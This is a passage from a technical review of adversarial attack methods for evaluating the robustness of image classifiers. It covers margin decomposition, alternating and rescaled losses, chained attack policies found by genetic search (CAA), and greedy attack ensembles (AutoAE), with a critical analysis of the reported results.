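The margin loss is itself a fixed sum, of the best wrong logit and the negative of the correct one. Its two parts can conflict in the same way as A and B above. Ma and colleagues, in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate this with a classifier that has one input number, and the following formulas reproduce the situation. The permitted change $x$ runs from −2 to 2, class 1 is correct, and

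$$z_1 = 0.8 - x, \qquad z_2 = -0.5x - 0.25x^3$$

At $x=0$ the slope of $z_2$ is −0.5 and the slope of $-z_1$ is +1. The margin therefore rises to the right, and PGD with small steps settles near $x = 0.82$, where the margin is −0.53 and the label is still correct. If the attacker maximizes $z_2$ alone, PGD moves left to $x=-2$, where $z_2$ is 3 and $z_1$ is 2.8, so the label is wrong.

To measure the conflict on a real network, Ma and colleagues consider only the pixel values where the two parts have gradients of opposite sign. They sum the absolute values of the margin's gradient separately over the pixel values where the wrong logit's gradient is larger ($r_1$) and those where the correct logit's is larger ($r_2$). The gradient imbalance ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means that neither part dominates overall. High ratios tend to go with overestimated robustness,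 but they don't predict the size of the overestimate, partly because the ratio can fall during the attack.

Their Margin Decomposition attack first maximizes one part of the margin and then the whole:

$$L^{(k)} = \begin{cases} \max_{i\neq y} z_i \ \text{ or } \ -z_y & \text{for the first 20 steps}\\ \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y & \text{for the remaining 80}\end{cases}$$

The first stage uses a different part at each restart. In both stages, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls to zero along a cosine curve.

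Ma and colleagues attacked 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and compared Margin Decomposition with the best of four other attacks: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, APGD with DLR, and ODI, which begins by pushing the logits in a random direction. They state that all attacks had the same total number of steps. Margin Decomposition gave a robust accuracy 0.54 to 1.96 points lower than the best of the others on 11 models, and 2.04 to 6.41 points lower on the remaining six. The gap was much larger against PGD alone. On Adv-Interp, a model trained on images blended toward other images, robust accuracy was 73.05 percent under PGD and 45.07 percent under Margin Decomposition. With 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD still left robust accuracy at 70.70 percent on a sample of 1,000 images.

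Label smoothing, a training method that spreads part of the target probability evenly over the wrong classes, is one cause. When Ma and colleagues added it to ordinary training without adversarial examples, robust accuracy rose from zero to 10.86 percent under PGD but stayed at zero under Margin Decomposition. Adding it to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.32 to 51.15 percent under PGD but lowered it from 44.70 to 44.54 percent under Margin Decomposition.

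The comparison with PGD does not isolate the effect of changing the loss, because PGD used steps of 0.8/255 and Margin Decomposition began with steps twenty times as large. In the one-number example above, a step of $2\epsilon = 4$ is enough for PGD to succeed with the ordinary margin loss. PGD jumps from 0 to the right end, where the slope is reversed, and then to the left end, where the label is wrong. Ma and colleagues found that a large first step clearly helped on real models too. They varied the length of the first stage from 5 to 50 steps but did not report a run with no first stage, which would have tested the ordinary margin loss with the same step sizes.

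Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. In 20-step PGD with a fixed step size, using only the highest wrong logit as the loss worked better than using the full margin on four models with high imbalance ratios, including Adv-Interp, but not on a standard adversarially trained model. Ma and colleagues also used their staged losses in SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. With the same number of iterations, its success rate rose by 10.9 to 17.4 points on three of these models. So changing the loss seems to matter by itself on unusually imbalanced models.

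Much of the advantage disappears when the attacks target each wrong class in turn. On Adv-Interp, the targeted version of Margin Decomposition left 37.54 percent accuracy, and APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 37.53 percent. Across all 17 models, targeted Margin Decomposition was at most 1.52 points better and at most 0.05 points worse. Targeting alone was not enough, since the MultiTargeted attack, which Ma and colleagues ran with small steps, left 66.30 percent on Adv-Interp.

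### Alternating whole losses

Antoniou and colleagues switch between the standard losses instead of splitting one of them. They divide a run of $T$ steps into $K$ equal stages, and each stage starts where the previous one stopped:

$$L^{(k)} = L_j \quad\text{for}\quad \frac{(j-1)T}{K} \le k < \frac{jT}{K},\qquad j = 1,\dots,K$$

With two losses and 100 steps, the attack uses cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the margin loss for the last 50. In the main experiment, the single-loss and alternating attacks used the same starting point, fixed step size ($\epsilon/4$) and number of steps (100).

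Alternating between losses strengthened the attack on all 25 models. Compared with the best single loss, a three-stage run with cross-entropy, margin and DLR lowered robust accuracy by 0.43 to 2.68 points. A two-stage run with cross-entropy and margin did almost as well, with average reductions of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 2.08 on ImageNet. Alternating between margin and DLR had almost no effect, presumably because the two formulas are so similar.

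Antoniou and colleagues also tried other ways to combine cross-entropy and the margin loss on the 15 CIFAR-10 models. They tested two weighted sums, one giving more weight to cross-entropy and the other to the margin loss, and a small ensemble that runs each loss separately for 50 steps. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four of the models and the average for all 15. The weighted-sum column uses the better of the two sums for each model.

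| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Weighted sum | Two separate runs | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 52.24 | 52.59 | 51.59 | 50.75 | 50.29 |
| Carmon | 62.09 | 60.86 | 60.85 | 60.18 | 60.00 |
| Zhang (2020) | 66.67 | 60.40 | 60.86 | 60.14 | 59.78 |
| Addepalli | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.96 | 51.78 | 51.45 |
| Average of 15 | 58.47 | 56.95 | 56.69 | 56.08 | 55.80 |

Even with the better of its two weights, the weighted sum did worse than the best single loss on four of the 15 models. Using the two losses in separate half-length runs did much better. Alternation beat the best single loss by an average of 1.05 points, of which 0.77 came from using both losses in separate half-length runs. Continuing from the first loss's result instead of starting over added the other 0.28.

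The order of the losses also matters. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss gave a robust accuracy 0.21 to 0.94 points lower than the reverse order on all 15 models. A plausible reason is that the attack explores several wrong classes early with cross-entropy, then concentrates on the nearest one with the margin loss. Antoniou and colleagues measured how far the image moved at each step. The movements became small after a while with a single loss, but with alternation they suddenly grew again at the switch.

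Switching the three-stage attack to GAMA's better step-size schedule lowered robust accuracy by only another 0.13 points on average, compared with 1.09 points from alternating the losses. Even with fixed steps, a single run came fairly close to AutoAttack on some models. It reduced robust accuracy to 59.97 percent on Carmon and colleagues' model and 50.27 percent on Engstrom and colleagues' model, whereas Croce and Hein measured 59.53 and 49.25 percent with the full AutoAttack ensemble.

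When each attack ran for 100 steps with the same step-size schedule, the three-stage attack gave a lower robust accuracy than GAMA on 11 of the 15 models and tied with it on two. It did better than Margin Decomposition on 13. Most differences were below 0.3 points, although GAMA was 1.10 points worse on Zhang and colleagues' 2020 model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Margin Decomposition because a single run of that attack can use only one part of the margin in its first stage. With five restarts it can use both parts, and the average difference falls from 0.12 to 0.10 points.

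Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA and Margin Decomposition may work mainly because they switch losses, not because they smooth the loss or rebalance its gradients. Their results make this plausible for ordinary robust models. But the 25 models they tested include none of the six on which Margin Decomposition had its largest advantage, so the results don't show that alternating whole losses would overcome strong gradient imbalance.

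### Choosing the target class for each image

An attack can also change its loss by changing the target class, and it can use the model's output to choose the order of the targets. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents the Minimum-Margin attack, which ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original image. The attack maximizes $z_t - z_y$ for the first class in the ranking, using APGD's rule for the step size. If it fails, it returns to the original image and tries the next class. It stops at the first success or after a fixed number of targets.

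For example, if the model labels an image as a cat, the ranking might be dog, deer, frog. If the attack toward "dog" succeeds, the other two don't run. The standard version runs 20 steps per target, so an image takes 60 steps if all three attacks fail.

On CIFAR-10, attacking three target classes achieved 99.13 percent of the success rate of attacking all nine, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, doing so achieved 99.49 percent of the success rate of attacking all 99, in 3 percent of the time. Ranking the targets using adversarial examples instead of the original images improved results only slightly.

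Gao and colleagues claim that their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3 percent of the computing time. On a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy was 46.69 percent under the three-target version and 46.12 percent under AutoAttack with targeted attacks. A longer version with nine targets and 100 steps each also gave 46.12 percent. The gap was larger on a model trained against margin-loss attacks, where robust accuracy was 46.77 percent under the three-target version and 45.26 percent under AutoAttack. The three-target version is therefore a useful quick test, but it can overestimate robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

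The comparison with single losses gave the attacks different numbers of runs. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD succeeded on 48.27 percent of images with cross-entropy, 49.13 percent with the untargeted margin loss and 51.36 percent with the Minimum-Margin loss. The Minimum-Margin result is the best over several targets, so part of the gain comes from the additional runs.

Gao and colleagues did isolate the loss in a second experiment, which kept 20-step PGD and the targeted margin but divided the margin by different quantities. The undivided logit margin broke 5,219 of 10,000 test images, the probability margin 5,172, and targeted DLR 5,078. DLR missed 143 of the images that the undivided logit margin broke and added only two. Sriramanan and colleagues had found the probability margin slightly better than the logit margin, but they used an untargeted, 100-step attack on another model, so neither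 result settles which margin is better in general.

### Rescaling and reweighting during the attack

The scale of the logits affects a cross-entropy attack but not the classifier's decisions, so Yu and Xu (2023) proposed choosing a scale that reduces rounding errors in the gradient. Their loss is called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors."

Rounding can remove part of the gradient well before the whole gradient vanishes. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. If the correct logit leads the runner-up by 18 and all other logits are far lower, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. The gradient on the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, is then zero, while the gradient on the runner-up logit is still about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. PGD can still take a step, but that step only raises the runner-up logit and no longer lowers the correct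 one.

Suppose the attacker divides all logits by the correct class's lead over the runner-up and multiplies them by a constant $T$. With $T=1$, the logits (20, 5, 3) and (200, 50, 30) both become (1.33, 0.33, 0.20), and the probability of the correct class is 0.59, far enough from 1 that the gradient does not vanish. The runner-up gets 53 percent of the upward push on the wrong classes, and the third class gets 47 percent. With $T=10$, the shares are 79 and 21 percent. As $T$ grows further, nearly all the push goes to the runner-up, and the attack follows the same direction as it would with the margin loss, as long as the computer can still represent the gradient accurately.

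*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends Yu and Xu's work by using theory to choose $T$. It treats targeted and untargeted attacks separately, each before and after the attack succeeds, because they lose precision at different points. An untargeted attack loses precision while the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and a targeted attack does so once the target's probability is near 1. The paper reports that the resulting loss, T-MIFPE, performed better in experiments.

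The balance between two losses can also shift without a schedule. Yong Xie and colleagues, in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the margin of probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla (p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

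The first term pushes the image away from the correct class, and the second pushes it toward the most likely wrong class. The ordinary logit margin is the same sum with both weights equal to 1. If the correct class has a probability of 0.7 and the most likely wrong class 0.2, the first term has 3.5 times the weight of the second. The weights become equal at the decision boundary, so the attack shifts its emphasis from leaving the correct class to reaching a particular wrong one. This loss still fails on a very confident model, for the same reason as cross-entropy. At logits of (20, 5, 3), $p_{\max}$ is only about $3\times10^{-7}$ and both terms are tiny.

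Their Probability Margin Attack uses this loss in the two-stage procedure of Margin Decomposition. The first 25 steps maximize either $p_{\max}$ or $-p_y$, and the remaining 75 maximize their sum. Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. They gave each untargeted attack 100 steps and report that theirs consistently outperformed existing individual attacks. Their experiments separate the effect of the loss from that of the step-size rule better than most earlier work, because they ran the competing losses, including MIFPE and a mixed loss based on Antoniou and colleagues' method, with PGD, APGD and the Margin Decomposition procedure.

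## What is gained by searching for a chain of attacks?

Alternating losses passes an image from one loss to the next within a single run of PGD. A chained attack extends this to whole attacks, each of which starts from the output of the one before. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, had a program choose the attacks, their order and their settings. They call the method CAA and each chain a policy. A policy of $N$ attacks computes

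$$x_n = P_S\big(A_n(x_{n-1};\,\epsilon_n,t_n)\big),\qquad x_0=x,\quad n=1,\dots,N$$

Attack $A_n$ takes $t_n$ steps and can move the image by up to $\epsilon_n$ from that attack's starting point. These changes add up along the chain, so the projection $P_S$ brings the total back within the budget. For example, if one attack raises a pixel by 6/255 and the next by another 5/255, the projection clips the total of 11/255 to the budget of 8/255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it scales down the whole change by a single factor.

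### How a chain can help or hurt

Mao and colleagues argue that an early attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary and so give later attacks a better starting point. The one-number classifier used above to explain Margin Decomposition shows how this could work. PGD with small steps on the margin moves right from $x=0$ and gets stuck near $x=0.82$. Suppose a second attack maximizes only $z_2$, the logit of the wrong class, but runs out of steps at $x=-1.5$, where the label is still correct. Both attacks fail when run separately. But if the margin attack starts from $x=-1.5$, its gradient points left, and it reaches $x=-2$, where the label is wrong.

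The opposite order can make an attack fail even though it works by itself. Suppose the attack on $z_2$ has enough steps to travel a distance of 2. It reaches −2 from the original image and succeeds. If the margin attack runs first, the attack on $z_2$ starts from 0.82 and stops at −1.18, where the label is still correct. The chain therefore misses an adversarial example that an ensemble would have found.

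Mao and colleagues illustrate chaining with a model that correctly classifies 90 percent of unchanged images. Its accuracy falls to 65 percent under a single attack, 56 percent under an ensemble of two attacks and 30 percent under a chain of the same two. One attack rotates and shifts the image, while the other, FGSM, changes pixel values in a single gradient step. The chain applies both changes to the same image, whereas each member of the ensemble applies only one. Some of the 26-point difference between the ensemble and the chain may therefore come from a larger permitted change rather than a better search.

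The same reservation applies to their most dramatic result. Two models that tell birds from bicycles were at least 95 percent accurate under each attack alone, but only 7.9 and 4.0 percent accurate under chains that could combine effects such as fog with changes to pixel values. With a single fixed budget, the projection prevents effects from accumulating in this way.

### What the program can choose

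The $\ell_\infty$ pool contains six attacks. FGSM, PGD and MI (PGD with momentum) use cross-entropy. CW is PGD with the margin loss. The other two are MultiTargeted, with nine target classes, and SPSA. The $\ell_2$ pool has its own versions of PGD, MI, CW and MultiTargeted, and adds Square Attack and DDN, which raises the classification error until the label is wrong and then shrinks the perturbation. Neither pool includes Croce and Hein's DLR loss, although the attacks that need a step size follow their method of setting it adaptively.

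Both pools also contain an "identity attack" that does nothing, so a policy can be shorter than $N$. Each attack has eight possible magnitudes and eight possible numbers of steps. With $|\mathbb{A}|$ attacks in the pool, the number of policies is

$$(8\times 8\times |\mathbb{A}|)^N$$

For the $\ell_\infty$ pool, $|\mathbb{A}|$ is 7 including the identity attack, so there are $448^3$, or about 90 million, policies with three attacks. Some of these are duplicates, because FGSM always takes one step and the identity attack has no settings. Without the duplicates, there are about 35 million, which is still far too many to try.

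### The genetic search

The program uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with two or more objectives, to search for policies. The objectives are to minimize robust accuracy and the number of gradient computations.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose policy P leaves 52 percent robust accuracy after 100 steps, Q leaves 50 percent after 200, R leaves 51 percent after 300, and S leaves 49 percent after 800. Q dominates R because it is both stronger and cheaper. Nothing dominates P, Q or S, since each offers a different compromise between strength and cost. The search runs as follows:

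1. The program draws 20 random policies, runs them on a set of search images and records both objectives for each.
2. It selects good policies as parents, exchanges parts between them and randomly changes some attacks or settings. This produces ten new policies.
3. It evaluates the new policies and puts them together with the old ones. The non-dominated policies rank first, then those that would be non-dominated if the first group were absent, and so on.
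4. It keeps the best-ranked policies for the next generation. If only part of a group fits, it prefers policies whose results differ most from their neighbors', which preserves a range of costs.
5. After 40 generations, it chooses one policy by a weighted sum of the two objectives.

With these settings, the program evaluates about 420 policies. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues ran the search on 4,000 training images and tested the chosen policy on all 10,000 test images.

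The weighted sum in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,(\text{number of images misclassified}) + \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n$$

and the program picks the policy with the lowest value. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\alpha$ is 0.001, so one more misclassified image is worth 1,000 steps. A gradient attack takes at most 200 steps, which limits a chain of three to 600. Taken literally, the formula therefore lets cost decide only between such chains when they break the same number of images.

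### The policies and their results

On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the search returned a chain of MultiTargeted with 50 steps, MultiTargeted with 25 steps and CW with 125 steps, all at the full magnitude of 8/255. As Mao and colleagues define it, MultiTargeted maximizes a margin, as CW does, so the chain combines targeted and untargeted forms of the same loss. They instead explain the choice as a margin attack assisting attacks based on cross-entropy.

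They transferred this policy unchanged to other models and also repeated the search for each model. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on seven CIFAR-10 models under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. "Separate attacks" is an ensemble of MultiTargeted, PGD and CW that the same program assembled.

| Model | AutoAttack | Separate attacks | Transferred chain | Chain searched for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
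| Standard adversarial training | 49.25 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| Zhang | 51.28 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| Hendrycks | 54.92 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| Carmon | 59.53 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |
| Ding | 41.44 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| Grathwohl | 8.15 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| Mustafa | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compared with AutoAttack, the transferred chain lowered robust accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.10 points on the first four models and by 0.28 to 0.68 points on the other three. The main benefit was that it needed less computation. The chain used 800 gradient computations per image: 450 for the first attack (50 steps for each of nine targets), 225 for the second and 125 for the third. Mao and colleagues count 4,850 for AutoAttack and therefore claim a sixfold speedup. This comparison leaves out the search, which took three days on a graphics processor.

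A new search for each model lowered robust accuracy by another 0.09 points on average. The policy also transferred well to other network types and datasets, where it left robust accuracy 0.19 to 0.45 points lower than AutoAttack did, and a new search lowered it by at most another 0.17 points. For an adversarially trained DenseNet, the new search found the same policy as the transferred one. For MNIST, it put the gradient-free SPSA between two MultiTargeted attacks, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that Square Attack, also gradient-free, was the strongest part of AutoAttack on MNIST.

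The reductions on ImageNet were larger. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, one adversarially trained model kept 40.03 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 38.30 percent under the transferred chain, and a second model kept 21.54 and 19.41 percent. Mao and colleagues state that they used 1,000 test images, but accuracy on 1,000 images can only be a multiple of 0.1 percent. Their description of the test must therefore be incomplete, which is a reason for some caution about the two-point reductions.

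Later comparisons were less favorable to CAA. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, collected CAA's results for 13 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with a separate attack policy for each model. CAA gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on seven models (by at most 0.15 points), the same on four, and slightly higher on two.

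Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, tested the transferred policy on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They reported that it left accuracy 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than AutoAttack did on five of six models, so it was the weaker attack there. On the sixth, which relies on an unusual form of regularization, it left 3.8 percent accuracy compared with AutoAttack's 6.0. One image changes accuracy by 0.2 points in this test, so the smallest gaps mean little.

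Sun and colleagues also wrote their own version of the CAA search, because Mao and colleagues had not released their code for it. In eight of 13 comparisons on CIFAR-10, the policy found by searching on the particular model did worse than the transferred one. In one case, the model kept 44.0 percent accuracy under the searched policy and 36.4 percent under the transferred one. Their version of the search may be weaker than the original, but the result shows that a new search can easily miss a good policy that is already known.

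### Is the gain due to chaining?

With 800 gradient computations each, the transferred chain reduced robust accuracy by 0.20 to 0.86 points more than the separate attacks in the table. The difference may not come from chaining alone, because the two methods also use different attacks. The chain runs MultiTargeted twice and has no PGD. A cleaner test would run the same three attacks with the same settings, once separately, each starting from the original image, and once in sequence.

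CAA is also partly an ensemble. In the preprint, Mao and colleagues count an image as broken if any intermediate result in the chain fools the model. The version published in 2021 describes an ensemble of all sub-policies, meaning every shorter chain that results from skipping attacks. This would protect against a poor starting point, since each attack would also run from the original image. But for an image that withstands every attack, it would increase the transferred policy's gradient computations from 800 to as many as 1,400. Both versions report the same accuracies, and both report 800 gradient computations, which matches the preprint's description.

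Antoniou and colleagues isolated the effect better and measured it at 0.28 points, though for losses within one short run. Chaining whole attacks may well give a similar gain on ordinary robust models.

Sun and colleagues use a search to choose whether each attack starts from the original image or from an earlier attack's output. The search combines NSGA-II with local search, which changes one setting at a time. The eight $\ell_\infty$ policies it found for CIFAR-10 contain a total of 15 attacks after the first attack in each policy. Eight of these start from an earlier attack's output and seven from the original image.

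Whether a later attack should start from the previous attack's output or from the original image seems to depend on the defense. On five fairly standard robust models, six of eight later attacks started from the previous output. On the other three models, where APGD alone left robust accuracy more than 25 points higher than AutoAttack did, five of seven started from the original image. One would expect this if an attack that fails badly leaves a poor starting point. Eight policies from a partly random search are weak evidence, but they give no reason to chain every attack.

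### What the user still has to decide

Liu and colleagues criticize CAA for leaving two choices to the user: the length of the policy, and the weight that picks one of the non-dominated policies. Among the four policies P to S, the best choice depends on the weight. Q is best if every 100 extra steps must lower robust accuracy by at least one point, and S is best if 1,000 extra steps per point are acceptable. Liu and colleagues avoid both choices with AutoAE, which builds an ensemble of independent attacks and determines its size automatically.

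*OASIS* (2026) applies the same kind of search to text classifiers and uses a fixed rule, TOPSIS, to select a compromise from the non-dominated chains. Nobody has to choose a policy by hand, but the length of the chain is still fixed in advance. *OASIS* also forbids using the same attack twice, which would have excluded the policy that Mao and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.

Mao and colleagues tested policies of one, two, three, five and seven attacks. Longer policies were stronger, but length mattered least under the $\ell_2$ norm. The five-attack $\ell_\infty$ policy ends with PGD at a magnitude of 2/255 and FGSM at 1/255, so its last two attacks can change the image only slightly. This suggests that using more than three or four attacks adds little when the pool has only six.

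They also compared search methods. NSGA-II found a policy that left 49.18 percent robust accuracy, compared with 50.02 percent for Bayesian optimization, 51.44 percent for reinforcement learning and 52.09 percent for random search. MultiTargeted alone left 50.12 percent, so a poor search can be worse than choosing the strongest single attack by hand. However, random search had only 100 attempts, about a quarter as many as NSGA-II. Sun and colleagues point out that random policies are also weaker because they often give every attack less than the full magnitude. With eight equally likely magnitudes, this happens in two thirds of random chains of three attacks. Their own search therefore starts with every magnitude at the maximum.

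NSGA-II's lead was less clear in *A3D* (2022), a software platform that includes several search methods for attack sequences. On seven CIFAR-10 defenses, NSGA-II's policy gave lower robust accuracy than random search's on five and higher on two. Differential evolution, which ignored compute and looked only for low robust accuracy, found the strongest policy on all seven, though its policies took three to four times as long to run. On one defense it left 36.6 percent accuracy, against 65.8 percent for NSGA-II.

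## Can an ensemble be assembled automatically within a fixed budget?

AutoAE, a program by Liu and colleagues, avoids the two choices that CAA leaves to the user. It goes back to ensembles of independent attacks. The user supplies a model, a set of images that the model labels correctly, a pool of attacks and a cap on the total number of steps. The program decides which attacks to run and for how long.

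### The greedy rule

AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most new images per step. Let $Q(A)$ be the share of images that ensemble $A$ breaks, and let $a$ be an attack that runs for $t_a$ steps. In each round the program adds the $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{Q(A\cup\{a\})-Q(A)}{t_a}$$

If two options tie, it takes the one with fewer steps. It stops when the best option breaks no new image or would push the total over the cap.

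Suppose there are ten images and a cap of 500 steps. Cross-entropy breaks images 1 to 4 in 50 steps and images 1 to 5 in 100. DLR breaks images 3 to 7 in 100 steps, and MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class in turn, breaks images 1 to 8 in 400. The last three columns give the number of new images broken per 100 steps in each round.

| Option | Breaks | Steps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
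|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, short | 1–4 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, long | 1–5 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | 3–7 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| MultiTargeted | 1–8 | 400 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

AutoAE first selects the short cross-entropy attack, then DLR. Together they use 150 steps and break seven images. Only MultiTargeted can break another, image 8, but adding it would bring the total to 550 steps, which exceeds the cap. AutoAE therefore stops at seven images, although MultiTargeted alone would have broken eight within the cap.

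With a cap of 550, AutoAE would add MultiTargeted and break eight images. The first two attacks would then be redundant, but AutoAE couldn't remove them, because it drops an attack only when the ensemble also contains a longer run of the same attack. Liu and colleagues state that dropping the shorter run doesn't weaken the ensemble. This is probably true in most cases but not certain for APGD, which places its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run, so the first 32 steps of a 160-step run can differ from a 32-step run.

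Redundant attacks waste fewer steps if the evaluator skips images that an earlier attack has already broken, as AutoAttack does. In the example with the higher cap, cross-entropy would run on ten images, DLR on six and MultiTargeted on three, for an average of 230 steps per image. MultiTargeted alone would take 400. The published evaluation script, *get_robust_accuracy_by_AutoAE.py*, instead runs every attack on all the images that the model labels correctly before any attack, and combines the results afterwards.

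Building the ensemble takes fairly little compute because independent attacks don't affect each other. The program can run each attack once on the construction images, record which images it breaks at each step count, and use the stored results to evaluate every combination. This doesn't work for a chain, because the result of the second attack depends on where the first one stopped. In the experiments described below, AutoAE took about half as many GPU hours as the search for a CAA policy.

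### Diminishing returns

The greedy rule works reasonably well because an attack can only become less useful as the ensemble grows. In the example, DLR breaks five new images when the ensemble is empty and three after cross-entropy has run.

To see why this always holds, take one image, a small ensemble and a larger one that contains it. If the larger ensemble already breaks the image, a new attack adds nothing to it, while it may still add something to the smaller one. If the larger ensemble doesn't break the image, the smaller one doesn't either, so the new attack adds the same amount to both. On each image, then, the gain for the larger ensemble is never greater than the gain for the smaller one. Averaging over all images gives, for any ensembles $A$ and $B$ and any attack $a$,

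$$Q(A\cup B\cup\{a\})-Q(A\cup B)\ \le\ Q(A\cup\{a\})-Q(A)$$

Functions with this property are called submodular. The argument requires each attack to give the same result every time, so Liu and colleagues fix the random seeds. It also requires each attack to start from the original image, because an attack that fails from there can succeed when it follows another attack in a chain.

### The bound on success

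Let $T$ be the number of steps in the ensemble that the greedy rule returns. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$Q(A)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\max_{A'}\,Q\big(A'(T)\big)$$

where $A'(T)$ is any other ensemble from the same pool, cut off after $T$ steps. Since $1-1/e$ is about 0.63, AutoAE breaks at least 63 percent as many images as the best possible ensemble of the same length.

The proof follows the gap between the two. Suppose that the greedy ensemble so far breaks fewer images than the best one does in $T$ steps, and call the difference $\Delta$. Adding all the attacks of the best ensemble would close the gap at a cost of $T$ steps, for an average gain of at least $\Delta/T$ per step. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those attacks must achieve this rate if it is added alone. The greedy rule picks the option with the highest rate, so an addition of $t$ steps closes at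 least a share $t/T$ of the gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}\le\Delta_{\text{old}}\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

For example, if the ensemble consists of four attacks of equal length, each leaves at most three quarters of the remaining gap, so all four leave at most $0.75^4$, or 32 percent, of the original gap. With more and shorter attacks, this bound rises toward $1/e$, about 37 percent, but never reaches it.

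In the ten-image example, $T$ is 150. No 150-step ensemble built from the four listed options breaks more than seven images, so the greedy result is the best possible for its length. The missed eighth image doesn't contradict the bound, because the cap of 500 doesn't appear in it.

The result can fall much further short of the best possible under the cap. Suppose that attack A breaks one image in 10 steps, attack B breaks all ten images in 500 steps, and the cap is again 500. AutoAE adds A first because it has the higher rate. B no longer fits, so the program stops with only one of the ten images broken. The bound still holds, because nothing in this pool does better in 10 steps. A user could guard against such cases by comparing the finished ensemble with the strongest single attack that fits under the cap, since that attack does better in both examples.

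The bound also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble. Another model may be vulnerable to different attacks, and no theorem limits how badly the ensemble could do on it, so transfer has to be tested experimentally.

Finding the best ensemble within a fixed budget is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even guaranteeing an approximation factor better than $1-1/e$ is NP-hard for the general form of this problem. A program guaranteed to do much better than AutoAE in every case would therefore probably be too slow for large pools.

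### The bound on steps

The second theorem concerns speed. Liu and colleagues define the expected number of steps until success as

$$C(A)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(1-Q(A(t))\big)$$

The sum is the number of steps that an image survives, averaged over all images. As the cap goes to infinity, the greedy ensemble's expected number of steps is at most four times the lowest possible value. Liu and colleagues leave out the proof and refer to a similar one by Streeter and Golovin from 2007.

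At least one attack can break each of eight images in the example. If the cap is removed and a success counts when an attack finishes, the greedy order breaks four of these images after 50 steps, three more after 150 and the last after 550. It averages 150 steps per image, compared with 400 for MultiTargeted alone. The factor of four is a worst case, and in this example the greedy order is the best possible order.

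No attack breaks images 9 and 10, so they add one to the sum at every step, and $C$ is infinite for every ensemble. The same happens with any model that withstands all the attacks on even one image, which includes every adversarially trained model in the experiments. The theorem is then uninformative, because both quantities it compares are infinite. It is informative again if we count only the images that attacks in the pool can break, as the calculation above does.

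### What AutoAE built

AutoAE's pool contained 11 attacks. Five exist in both an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ version: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB, CW (PGD with the margin loss) and MultiTargeted. The eleventh, DDN, works only with $\ell_2$. AutoAE could therefore choose among five attacks for $\ell_\infty$ and six for $\ell_2$, each with one start and eight possible step counts. All of them use gradients. The pool did not include Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack.

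Liu and colleagues set the cap at 1,000 steps and used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They built one ensemble on an adversarially trained $\ell_\infty$ model and another on an $\ell_2$ model, both from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues. They deliberately chose older models, which ranked only 49th and 14th on their respective RobustBench leaderboards, to test whether the ensembles would work on newer ones.

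The script lists the seven additions for $\ell_\infty$, which together use 854 steps: DLR (32), cross-entropy (32), MultiTargeted (63), FAB (63), MultiTargeted (126), DLR (160) and MultiTargeted (378). Removing the shorter duplicates leaves four attacks.

| Norm | Cross-entropy | DLR | MultiTargeted | FAB | DDN | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 32 | 160 | 378 | 63 | – | 633 |
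| $\ell_2$ | 32 | 32 | 63 | – | 625 | 752 |

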